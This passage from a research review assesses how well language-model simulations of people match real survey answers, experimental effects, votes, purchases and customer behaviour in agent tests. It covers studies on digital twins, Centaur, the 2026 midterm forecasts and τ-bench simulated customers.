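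The choice of measure doesn't fully explain why the results differ. Park and colleagues' interview twins predicted people's answers clearly better than guessing the most common answer, while the Twin-2K-500 twins did worse than guessing the average. The most likely reason is that Park and colleagues' twins were given information closer to the questions they were tested on. Park and colleagues interviewed people about their lives, politics and families, then scored the twins on survey questions about the same subjects. The Twin-2K-500 twins were based on records of personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and Peng and colleagues tested them on subjects as distant as online advertising and creative ideas.

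Results within the Twin-2K-500 panel support this explanation. On ten questions about support for policies, Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini captured about 24% of the stable, question-specific variation. On the other 29 questions they analyzed, it captured less than 1%, although people's answers were nearly as stable. The records included party and ideology, which help predict policy views. For the other questions, they could not determine whether the records lacked useful information or the model failed to use it.

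A Dutch study, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), gave the models a more relevant history and still found modest gains. It built twins from people's background details and survey answers from before 2023, then tested them on the same people's later answers. On recurring surveys about subjects such as health, work and politics, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person, 50.7% with background details, and 53.1% with a written profile and the most relevant earlier answers. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest match rate, at 53.6%.

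The personas improved the overall distributions much more than the individual matches. But when Jia and colleagues sorted people and twins into types by their answers, in nearly every test the two sets of types overlapped about as much as they would by chance. A company that used the twins to segment its customers would therefore have found the wrong segments.

The Dutch twins were most accurate on questions where answers varied little, and for people who answered much as others did. Guessing the most common answer also works well in those cases. Ahn and colleagues point out that Jia and colleagues did not include that guess as a benchmark, so part of the twins' apparent success may not depend on information about the individual.

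Accuracy also varied by topic in a study of Taiwanese voters. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models each voter's demographics and answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey, then asked them to predict the voter's answers to 14 others. The models averaged 67% accuracy on which party would best improve welfare, a question closely tied to party loyalty. They averaged 23% on where the voter stood between independence and unification with China. That question had 11 possible answers, which makes an exact match harder, but a conventional statistical model still reached 56%.

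Ku and colleagues suggest that safety training made the language models hedge on such a sensitive subject. But hedging towards the middle would make the answers vary less, and two of the three models' answers varied more than the voters' did.

### Comparisons with ordinary prediction

Ku and colleagues' conventional model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on other voters' answers to the question it had to predict, an approach called supervised prediction. Overall, it predicted 58.3% of answers correctly, compared with 52.1% for the best language model, Qwen3.5 27B, and 46.6% for always guessing the most common answer.

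Ku and colleagues describe the language model as reaching about 90% of the supervised random forest's score. Always guessing the most common answer reaches 80% by the same calculation, so the language model closes about half of the gap between that baseline and the random forest. The prompt also included the overall distribution of voters' answers to each question the model had to predict, which would not be available for a new question.

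Supervised prediction also shows how much useful information the personas contain. The figures below give the share of variation in people's answers explained by a standard regression and by a language model, both using the same records. The regression learned from other people's answers to each question.

| Data | Regression | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' 19 studies | 9.0% | 4.4% (GPT-4.1) |
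| Twin-2K-500 | 15.4% | 5.3% (GPT-4.1-mini) |
| European Social Survey | 19% | 8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The European figures are the squares of the correlations with the matched person's answers, 0.436 for the regression and 0.279 for Gemini. In all three cases, the language model explained between a third and a half as much of the variation as the regression, so it left useful information in the persona unused. But the regressions also left more than four fifths of the variation unexplained, so a language model that matched them would still predict individuals poorly.

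Park and colleagues' twins came closer to the accuracy of supervised prediction. Given interviews and survey answers, Claude Opus 5.5 matched 72.8% of General Social Survey answers. Decision trees matched 72.6% using demographics and other survey answers, without the interviews. With survey answers alone, the twins matched 69.3%. The best result, 75.2%, came from a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, after Park and colleagues fine-tuned it on other participants' interviews and answers to the same questions. When they fine-tuned it with only demographics to describe each person, it matched 62.2%.

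This result may differ from the finding that fine-tuning made twins worse because the two studies used different training data. Park and colleagues trained their model on the questions it would have to answer, whereas Peng and colleagues trained theirs on the panel's old questions and tested it on new ones.

Unlike a supervised model, a twin can answer a question that nobody has answered yet. To measure this advantage, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on increasing numbers of participants. It needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. Even with 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. A company that can survey 200 of its customers could therefore use a supervised model to rank the rest about as well as the twins would, provided it already holds similar records on all of them.

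## Repeating experiments with simulated participants

A simulation that matches people's current answers may not predict how a message, price or rule would change those answers. To estimate this change, called a treatment effect, a researcher can, for example, show a leaflet to half of the personas and compare their answers with those of the other half.

Suppose an experiment tests whether a leaflet saying the rush-hour charge will pay for buses changes support for the charge among residents of the invented city. The effect is the difference in support between residents who read the leaflet and those who don't. A simulation can therefore get the overall level of support wrong and the effect right, or the reverse.

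| | No leaflet | Leaflet | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 45% | 50% | +5 points |
| Simulation A | 60% | 65% | +5 points |
| Simulation B | 47% | 48% | +1 point |

Simulation A overstates support by 15 points in both conditions, so the errors cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Simulation B is never more than two points out, but it is too high without the leaflet and too low with it, so it shows an effect of one point instead of five. The simulated effect equals the real effect plus the error with the leaflet minus the error without it. A model that estimates levels of support poorly can therefore still predict effects well, provided that the leaflet doesn't change its error. The leaflet might change it, because a change in the prompt can also change the background that the model assumes, as Gui and Toubia showed with grocery prices.

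### Seventy survey experiments

The best evidence that these errors often cancel comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They had GPT-4 simulate how participants would respond in each condition of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, then compared the conditions. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones.

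In 2026, *Nature* published an updated version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. It covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, again from 70 experiments. GPT-4's predictions still correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Recalling published results doesn't explain this accuracy, because the correlation stayed high for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, though GPT-4 could have learned from earlier studies of similar messages.

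The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to the economist Steve Bickley, who reviewed the study for The Conversation. Such predictions would be more useful to a council for choosing among five leaflets than for deciding whether to print any. If a leaflet is worth printing only when it raises support by at least 4 points, a prediction of 6 could lead the council to print one that actually raises support by 3.

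Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments with the same goal, possibly because treatments in a megastudy resemble one another. Ranking 20 similar messages about vaccination, for example, is harder than predicting whether a news story about a scandal or a reworded tax question will change more minds. Expert forecasters seem to have found the task hard too, since their pooled predictions were about as accurate as the model's.

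Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone. Averaging helps when two forecasters make partly different mistakes. If their errors have the same variance v and correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance v(1 + ρ)/2. When ρ is 0.5, this variance is a quarter lower than that of either forecaster alone.

Bickley also notes that the predictions were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, but Pew's comparison of toplines found especially large errors for Republicans. The two studies used different models and questions, but even a single model could be wrong about what Republicans think and still predict fairly accurately what would change their minds.

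### Forecasting an experiment without simulating anyone

A researcher can also skip the simulated participants and ask a model directly how many points the leaflet will add. The model can use what it has learned about experiments, including that most leaflets change few minds. A simulated participant sees only the leaflet and the question, and the researcher calculates the effect from many participants' answers.

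Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had language models directly forecast the results of a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effect sizes, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Other researchers asked GPT-4 to pick the actual outcomes of published field experiments, mostly in economics. It was right about 78% of the time but did worse on studies about gender or non-Western countries, according to *Simulating Public Opinion*.

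Neither result is evidence that a model can stand in for participants, because a forecast contains no individual answers. Even a simulation that gets the average effect right may be wrong about how individuals respond. If a leaflet raises the scores of one person in ten by 50 points on a 100-point scale and does not change the rest, the average effect is 5 points. A simulation in which everyone's score rises by 5 points gives the same average, but a campaign relying on it would not know to look for the one in ten who can be persuaded.

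### Classic experiments and economic games

Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. They recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, according to *The AI interviewer*. An interaction is a difference between effects. If a leaflet raises support by 8 points among renters and 2 points among owners, the interaction is 6 points. Simulating it correctly requires errors to cancel across four averages, instead of the two needed for a single effect. Interactions are also harder to measure in people, so some of the published ones may be chance results that no simulation should reproduce.

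Aher and colleagues' "Turing Experiments" covered behavioural economics, psycholinguistics, social psychology and collective intelligence. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that larger models often reproduced human patterns more faithfully, but that the models' training data might have included the original studies.

Results from economic games are less consistent. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Ma in which giving models human identities did not make them play consistently like people. Results varied with the prompt and even between models from the same family.

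Trust games add a second decision. One player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player chooses how much to return. The interview-based digital twins described earlier predicted choices about sharing and entrusting money no better than the average choice did. A persona's wording can also change how trusting a model is. When Sakamoto and colleagues gave models either broad or more specific values, switching between English and Japanese affected trust only with the specific values, according to *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026).

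### Small changes in wording

Schröder and colleagues tested whether models respond to a change in meaning when most of the words stay the same. They took 30 moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter. They then randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions.

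| Change in the scenario | Average human rating | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers → notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

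Human ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points. GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. Ratings from Centaur, a version of Llama that psychologists trained to predict people's choices in experiments, moved by 1.25. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios and at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones.

A researcher who had checked only the original scenarios would have had good reason to trust the models. The simulated effects here were also too small, while those in the 70 survey experiments were too large, so halving every simulated effect would correct the survey experiments but make these results worse.

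The models are now old, and some of the reworded scenarios are bizarre, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. People disagreed widely about many of the scenarios, so an average rating near zero does not always mean they found the act neutral. But the campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners is easy to understand, and GPT-4o-mini rated it almost as highly as the original scenario.

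Models can also reach human-like judgements while giving different reasons for them. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared how people and five models judged someone who disclosed information through different channels. The models reproduced some of the overall patterns but rated disclosure as more prosocial and less hostile than people did. In four of the five, competitive motives were less closely related to judgements of the person's character than they were in people. Such a model could misjudge the effect of a message that works by making someone's motives look competitive, even if it had matched people's judgements before.

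### Changing people's minds

Pohl and colleagues ran a matched experiment on persuasion. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants rated their position on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and rated it again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each participant from a persona with demographic details, personality scores and familiarity with the topic.

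When the prompt also gave the participant's real starting position, five of the six models did not systematically overestimate or underestimate the final position. Errors for individual participants were still substantial. GPT-5-mini's average final position was 0.01 points from the human average, but it missed individual participants' positions by an average of 0.82 points. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest average individual error, at 0.64 points.

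The models changed position more often than real participants, who mostly kept their original view, but the models' changes were usually smaller. The simulated participants agreed with one another about which comments were convincing, whereas real participants disagreed. A real participant's ranking of the comments was almost unrelated to the model's. A platform using the simulation to find its most persuasive comments would have learned little about which ones convinced its users.

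When Pohl and colleagues withheld the participants' real starting positions, none of the six models could produce realistic ones. The models gave too few strong opinions, and the final positions of all six differed systematically from people's. Removing the demographic details or personality scores had no consistent effect in the three models they tested this way, which is unsurprising because those traits barely predicted how the real participants changed their minds.

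Proma, Druckman and colleagues found a similar problem when they repeated an established study of how beliefs spread through social networks (*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, 2026). Twelve models got the initial distribution of beliefs wrong and then conformed to those around them more than people did. Many simulations of online debate run for several rounds, each starting from the positions the last one produced. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may build up over these rounds, which they call "simulation drift", even if the first round starts from real people's views.

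### Centaur

Most of these studies used general-purpose models. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on the results of psychology experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, and trained the model to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far.

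The researchers tested Centaur on the 10% of participants left out of its training. Its score was equivalent to giving each person's actual choice a probability of 64%. The figure was 57% for specialised cognitive models, which psychologists design for one kind of task, and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

Centaur also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. When a familiar task featured magic carpets instead of spaceships, Centaur gave participants' actual choices a probability of 60%, compared with 54% for a cognitive model. On a task with three options, Centaur's figure was 66% and the cognitive model's was 38%, which is barely better than guessing. On logical reasoning problems, a subject that Binz and colleagues had kept out of the training data, Centaur gave participants' answers a probability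 of 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

These scores measure how well Centaur predicts a real person's next choice when it can see their earlier ones. When Centaur simulates a participant, it must continue from its own earlier choices instead. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, show why a model that predicts real people's choices well can still fail to simulate a participant.

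In a game with two slot machines, machine A might pay out more often for the first 50 rounds and machine B after that. Suppose a player chooses A until round 55, notices the change and chooses B until round 100. A model that always predicts the player's previous choice would be right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. If the same model played the game itself, starting with A, it would choose A in every round.

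Namazova and colleagues found a milder version of this failure in Centaur. It predicted choices in such a game better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all. Llama adapted more naturally. Both were compared with a standard learning model rather than real players, so this result is indirect evidence about people. In a card-sorting test where the rule changed without warning, Centaur made many more errors than people did.

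The two teams disagree about a third game, which gives players either one free choice or six. People with six choices explore more, because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had already let Centaur play this game alone, and reported that it earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues tracked how often it chose the better machine during the game, and found that it reproduced neither the effect of having more choices nor people's improvement over time. A simulated player can earn about as much as people while playing differently, so a test should include the effect that the experiment was designed to measure.

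*mini-psych-agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides interactive versions of 25 psychological tasks for testing models as simulated participants. A model acting alone may reach situations that no human participant was in, so there is no human choice to compare with its own. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network on human data for each task and scored the model's choices by how likely the network estimated a person would be to make them. Giving models a memory of earlier rounds raised their scores, mainly by making their choices more predictable rather than more human-like. The scores also depend on the network being right about situations for which it has no human data.

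### Shortcuts and the lack of a theory

Centaur may also have learned patterns in people's choices that have little to do with the task. For example, someone who has alternated between two buttons will probably keep alternating, whatever the buttons mean. Xie and Zhu raised this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, and Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University tested it further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025).

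Liu and Ding used the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. When they deleted the instructions, Centaur still predicted choices better than the cognitive models on all four. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, it predicted better than the cognitive models on two. When they replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time, Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices.

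That last result is less damaging than it sounds. The prompt still included the participant's earlier choices, which were not all J, so a good predictor should expect the participant to keep ignoring the instruction to choose J. Centaur also did best with the original instructions, so it used them to some extent. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026), Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that the critique shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the wider research programme. Centaur's developers had not answered Live Science's questions before publication.

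Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), object that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, it could recall up to 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven, and would give reaction times of one millisecond when prompted to. This is a more extreme case of the excessive rationality that Peng and colleagues found in digital twins. In Bakis' article, Binz suggests using Centaur to develop experiments before running them with people. But a psychologist who used it to choose the length of a memory test could pick a list too long for any human participant to remember.

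They also argue that predicting behaviour does not explain it. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues add that a model can fit human behaviour closely without Centaur's training. On one well-known learning task, general models that had only looked up a description of the task came close to Centaur's fit.

Later work by Centaur's developers partly addresses the complaint about theory. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), they used Centaur's predictions as a target, refining a simple, readable model of a task until it predicted choices almost as well as Centaur. Psychologists can examine the readable model even if they can't interpret Centaur. But Centaur may not be necessary for this. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a system in which a language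 model writes cognitive models as code, without fine-tuning. Those models predicted behaviour at least as well as Centaur.

The developers have also expanded their data to about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. Using this data, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that the training that turns models into useful assistants makes them worse at modelling human behaviour. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that the effect grows with each new generation of models. Researchers therefore can't assume that the newest chatbot will make the best simulated participant.

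### Famous findings and missing failures

A model trained on accounts of a famous experiment may reproduce its result even if the finding is wrong. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu tested GPT-3.5 on 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology studies with new participants and failed to reproduce many of them. If people no longer show an effect but the model does, the model is repeating the published result. Researchers should compare a simulation with both the original study and the most recent human replication.

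The choice of studies can also hide a simulation's false alarms. Experiments usually become famous because they found an effect, so a model that always predicts one will do well on them. Suppose a simulation detects 90% of real effects but also reports an effect in 60% of cases where there is none. It would reproduce nine out of ten famous studies with real effects. If a charity then used it to test 40 new fundraising messages, of which ten work, it would approve nine that work and 18 that don't, so two thirds of the messages it recommended would be useless.

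A fair test should include experiments that found no effect and results that the model could not have read. The 70 survey experiments come closer to this than a set of classic experiments would, because researchers had registered their plans before seeing the results and some of the studies were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. But the experiments measured Americans' survey answers, which may differ from what those people would do.

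## Tests against votes, purchases and real conversations

Votes, purchases and conversations are harder to simulate than survey answers, because what people do also depends on things a questionnaire leaves out. Someone may prefer a candidate and still stay at home on election day, or like a new toothpaste and still buy whichever brand is discounted. Real behaviour is also a better benchmark than survey answers, which contain errors.

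If a test uses past behaviour, the model may have read about the outcome. Researchers can rule this out by recording the forecast before the event. But the model can still use earlier elections and any early polls in its training text, so an accurate forecast wouldn't prove that it had worked out people's votes from their personas.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Verasight ran such a test on 14 competitive US Senate races in the November 2026 election. It wrote 1,000 personas per state and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each party's candidate. It fixed its forecasts five weeks before the election, then compared both the forecasts and that day's polling averages with the preliminary returns.

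| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error that remains without that lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count more. Its square equals the squared average lean plus the squared remaining error, which gives the third row (8.3² − 5.7² ≈ 6.0²). Nearly two thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the simulation's larger lean towards Republicans.

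Fourteen races are too few to show how much worse the simulation was. If the errors were unrelated, two equally accurate methods would differ by at least this much about a third of the time. Both methods probably had larger errors in the same races, which makes the difference somewhat more informative. But all 14 races took place on the same day and in the same national mood, so an error of a few points in the same direction across them could reverse in another year. Verasight, which sells human surveys, fixed the forecasts in advance, so it could not pick an unflattering version of the simulation afterwards, but it did design the simulation.

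The simulation also relied on human data. Verasight drew the personas from a table of 21 million combinations of voters' traits, adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on party identification. The model therefore started with the electorate of a good Republican year and had to predict which voters had changed their minds. Its errors were largest for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose party and past vote are least useful for prediction. Compared with CNN's poll of voters, the simulation usually got the direction of differences between groups right but understated their size.

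A second simulation erred in the other direction. In *Polling Without People*, published in *PS: Political Science & Politics*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated one week of polling on the House of Representatives elections. The personas had biographies and memories of important events, and some also saw news. The model used several steps, based on how people answer survey questions, to determine whether each persona would vote and for whom. The researchers then estimated the vote for each type of person and place, and weighted the estimates by the number of such people in the population.

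The simulation gave Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, while the polling average gave them 8.7. Democrats won by 14 points, 56% to 42%, according to *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (Montanaro and Conley, 2026). The simulation overestimated the margin by 4.7 points and the polls underestimated it by 5.3. An earlier count, in Political Wire's *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (2026), would make the polls slightly more accurate than the simulation, so neither method was clearly more accurate.

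Jonaitis and colleagues could compare their simulation only with polls, and described a persistent leftward bias in it. About half of the ten-point gap between the simulation and the polls turned out to be polling error. Adding biographies, memories and news to the personas moved the result towards Democrats, compared with using demographic details alone. Personas that saw news favoured Democrats more than those that relied on memory, but this difference was uncertain.

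The two simulations used different personas and covered different races, so it is unclear why one leaned right and the other left. Shifting both results towards the same party would not have improved both.

### Turning written reactions into ratings

Companies usually test new products by asking people how likely they are to buy them. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) simulated 57 such surveys, in which 9,300 Americans had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy proposed personal care products. The researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive, which makes such products, and the consultancy PyMC Labs.

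When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for a rating directly, the models mostly answered 3, while people mostly answered 4 or 5. They therefore let the models react in words and converted the words into ratings:

1. The model receives a persona and a picture of the product idea, and writes a short reaction.
2. A second program, called an embedding model, turns the reaction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for five reference statements, one for each rating.
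3. The researchers measure how similar the reaction is to each statement.
4. They subtract the lowest of the five similarities from all of them, then scale the results to sum to 100%.

Suppose the reaction is "I'd probably try it, but it's a bit expensive", and its similarities to the five statements are 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.62 and 0.58. Subtracting the lowest, 0.40, from each leaves 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. Scaling these to add up to 100% gives a weight of 0% to a rating of 1, 9% to a 2, 18% to a 3, 40% to a 4 and 33% to a 5, for an average rating of about 4.0. The researchers averaged the results from six sets of reference statements.

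This raised the similarity between GPT-4o's distribution of ratings and the human one from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. But the conversion would produce ratings from 2 to 5 even if every simulated customer wrote the sentence above. A realistic distribution is therefore weak evidence that simulated customers disagree with one another as real ones do.

Maier and colleagues also report that the method reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability. This figure measures how well the simulation ranked the 57 products, and nobody answered the survey twice. The researchers repeatedly split each product's human respondents into two random halves and calculated

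(correlation between simulated and human product averages) / (correlation between the two human halves).

The products' average ratings were all close to 4, so chance differences between the two halves could easily change the ranking. If the halves correlated at 0.70, a score of 90% would mean a correlation of only 0.63 between the simulation and people.

Scores can exceed 100% because both halves contain sampling error. A forecast of each product's true average would contain none, so it would correlate with one half at √0.70 ≈ 0.84 and score 120%.

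A method can also do well on ranking and badly on distribution, or the reverse. Direct ratings from GPT-4o scored about 80% on ranking, although their distribution was unrealistic. Removing the demographic details from Gemini's personas raised the similarity of its distribution to 0.91 but lowered its ranking score from 92% to 50%, so a company that checked only the distribution would have chosen a version that was much worse at telling good products from bad ones.

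The researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do less well on others. On another question, about how relevant each product was, the method scored 82% on ranking, while simply asking Gemini to convert its own written reactions into ratings scored 91%.

Even a perfect score would not show that the simulation predicts sales. People can say "I would probably buy it" without spending anything, while a real purchase depends on their budget, the advertising they have seen and the rival products on the shelf. If 70% of people say they would probably buy a toothpaste but only 10% do, a perfect simulation of the survey predicts 70%. The ranking of products could change too, because an unusual product might attract interest in a survey and then lose to a cheaper brand in the shop.

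### Two years of grocery purchases

Purchase records show what people bought rather than what they said they would buy. In Research World's *Synthetic Consumers Are Not Fake Humans*, Adriana Rocha, who has founded two AI companies, describes a test that used two years of grocery purchases by 2,500 American households. Rocha's team summarised each household in 39 measures, such as average spending per trip, and asked six models how that household would behave in 22 shopping scenarios.

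The models did best on price sensitivity and moderately well on habits that people may see as part of who they are, such as buying organic food. They did worst on how often households shopped, how much they bought at once and whether they would switch stores. Rocha suggests that a model can play a recognizable character, such as a bargain hunter, but that a figure like 2.3 shopping trips a week doesn't describe one.

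Adding a personality profile to the purchase data made predictions less accurate for every model. If a household always bought the same brands but its profile described it as open to new experiences, the model could base its prediction on the profile instead of the purchases. In an earlier stage, simulated people's answers to a personality questionnaire had correlated at 0.83 with the personality scores in their prompts, but this only shows that the models could repeat what they had been told.

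Rocha concludes that simulated shoppers can help companies screen product ideas but can't forecast sales. The article gives no accuracy figure for the purchase predictions, so it is hard to judge how badly the models did. Some scenarios also seem to have no recorded outcome to check the predictions against. One was about how a very regular shopper would react if the store changed its whole layout. The model predicted that the shopper would grumble and adapt, while Rocha inferred from the household's data that the shopper was more likely to go elsewhere. Unless the store did change its layout, this compares one prediction with another.

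Records of what people click avoid that difficulty. Lu and colleagues compared simulated shoppers with real online shopping sessions step by step and found substantial differences, according to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026).

### Simulated customers in tests of AI agents

τ-bench is a widely used test of AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as changing a booking. In the test, another model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. It receives a goal and some personal details, then talks to the agent, which can look up and change records in a database. The agent passes if it leaves the database in the correct state and gives the customer any information they needed.

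*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain polite language | 15.3% | 49.0% |
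| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to volunteer more information. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated one opens with a full name, email address and order number. Real customers were more likely to complain and insist, whereas simulated customers often dropped a request and politely tried another. The researchers counted these behaviours mainly by searching for certain words in all of the customer's messages, so the figures don't show how people reacted to particular mistakes.

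These differences can change which agent looks better. Suppose agent A completes 90% of tasks when customers give their booking number at once and 50% when they don't, while agent B completes 75% either way. If 40% of real customers give the number at once, A completes 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66% of tasks, fewer than B. If 80% of simulated customers do so, A completes 82% in the simulation, and an airline that relied on that result would wrongly choose A over B.

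An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 shopping tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two equally good agents could therefore score about nine points apart if they were tested with different simulated customers.

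The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 of the tasks. They chose tasks so that the agent's success rates with simulated customers were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages are close because the errors partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent's success rate with simulated customers was 0%, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, but where that rate was 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Some of the gap on the 0% tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. They ran each task five times, and an agent that completes a task 30% of the time still has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing all five.

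The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, though that group included only 22 Black participants. The simulated customers also predicted the agent's performance less accurately for Black participants. A shop relying on their scores to decide whether its assistant worked for all customers would have missed the problem.

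Conversations with simulated and real customers also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with each group. The agent alone was at fault in about half of the failures with simulated customers, but in only a quarter of those with real customers. In most of the other failures with real customers, the customer had misunderstood the task or left something out. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too little time helping the agent recover from customers' mistakes.

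The people in both studies were paid to play a customer. Someone whose flight has really been cancelled may be less patient, so the gap between simulated and real customers could be larger than the studies found.

### Simulated users as judges

Some developers also have simulated users rate the system they have just used. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings with people's ratings of the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, but it was slightly less likely to mark the task as completed.

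People also often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A company therefore can't use the higher pass rates with simulated customers to judge how satisfied its real customers would be.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in testing assistants. Giving them user profiles brought their ratings closer to human ones. The two conclusions are compatible if the aim is to rank assistants, because simulated users who rated every assistant one point too high would still put them in the right order.

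*PersonaEval* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of testing to surveys, chatbots and websites. For each application, the researchers chose 50 relevant personas from a collection of invented Americans published by the chipmaker Nvidia. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the application as each persona and filled in a rating form. A chatbot that recommended beauty products got lower ratings from simulated salon workers and nail professionals, who wanted professional supplies and ingredient details, than from personas looking for everyday products.

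A developer could use such complaints as ideas for improvement. But the evidence that the simulated users were realistic comes from human judges, who rated how well each one's behaviour fitted its persona. A caricature of a nail technician would score well on that test. Liu and colleagues leave comparisons with real users to future work, so it is unknown whether real nail technicians would rate the chatbot similarly.

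### Models trained to imitate users

Assistants may make poor simulated users because their developers trained them to be helpful and well organised. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduces UserLM-8b, a model trained to write the user's side of a conversation. It behaved more like real users than assistants playing users did, and so gave a better estimate of how well an assistant would perform with people.

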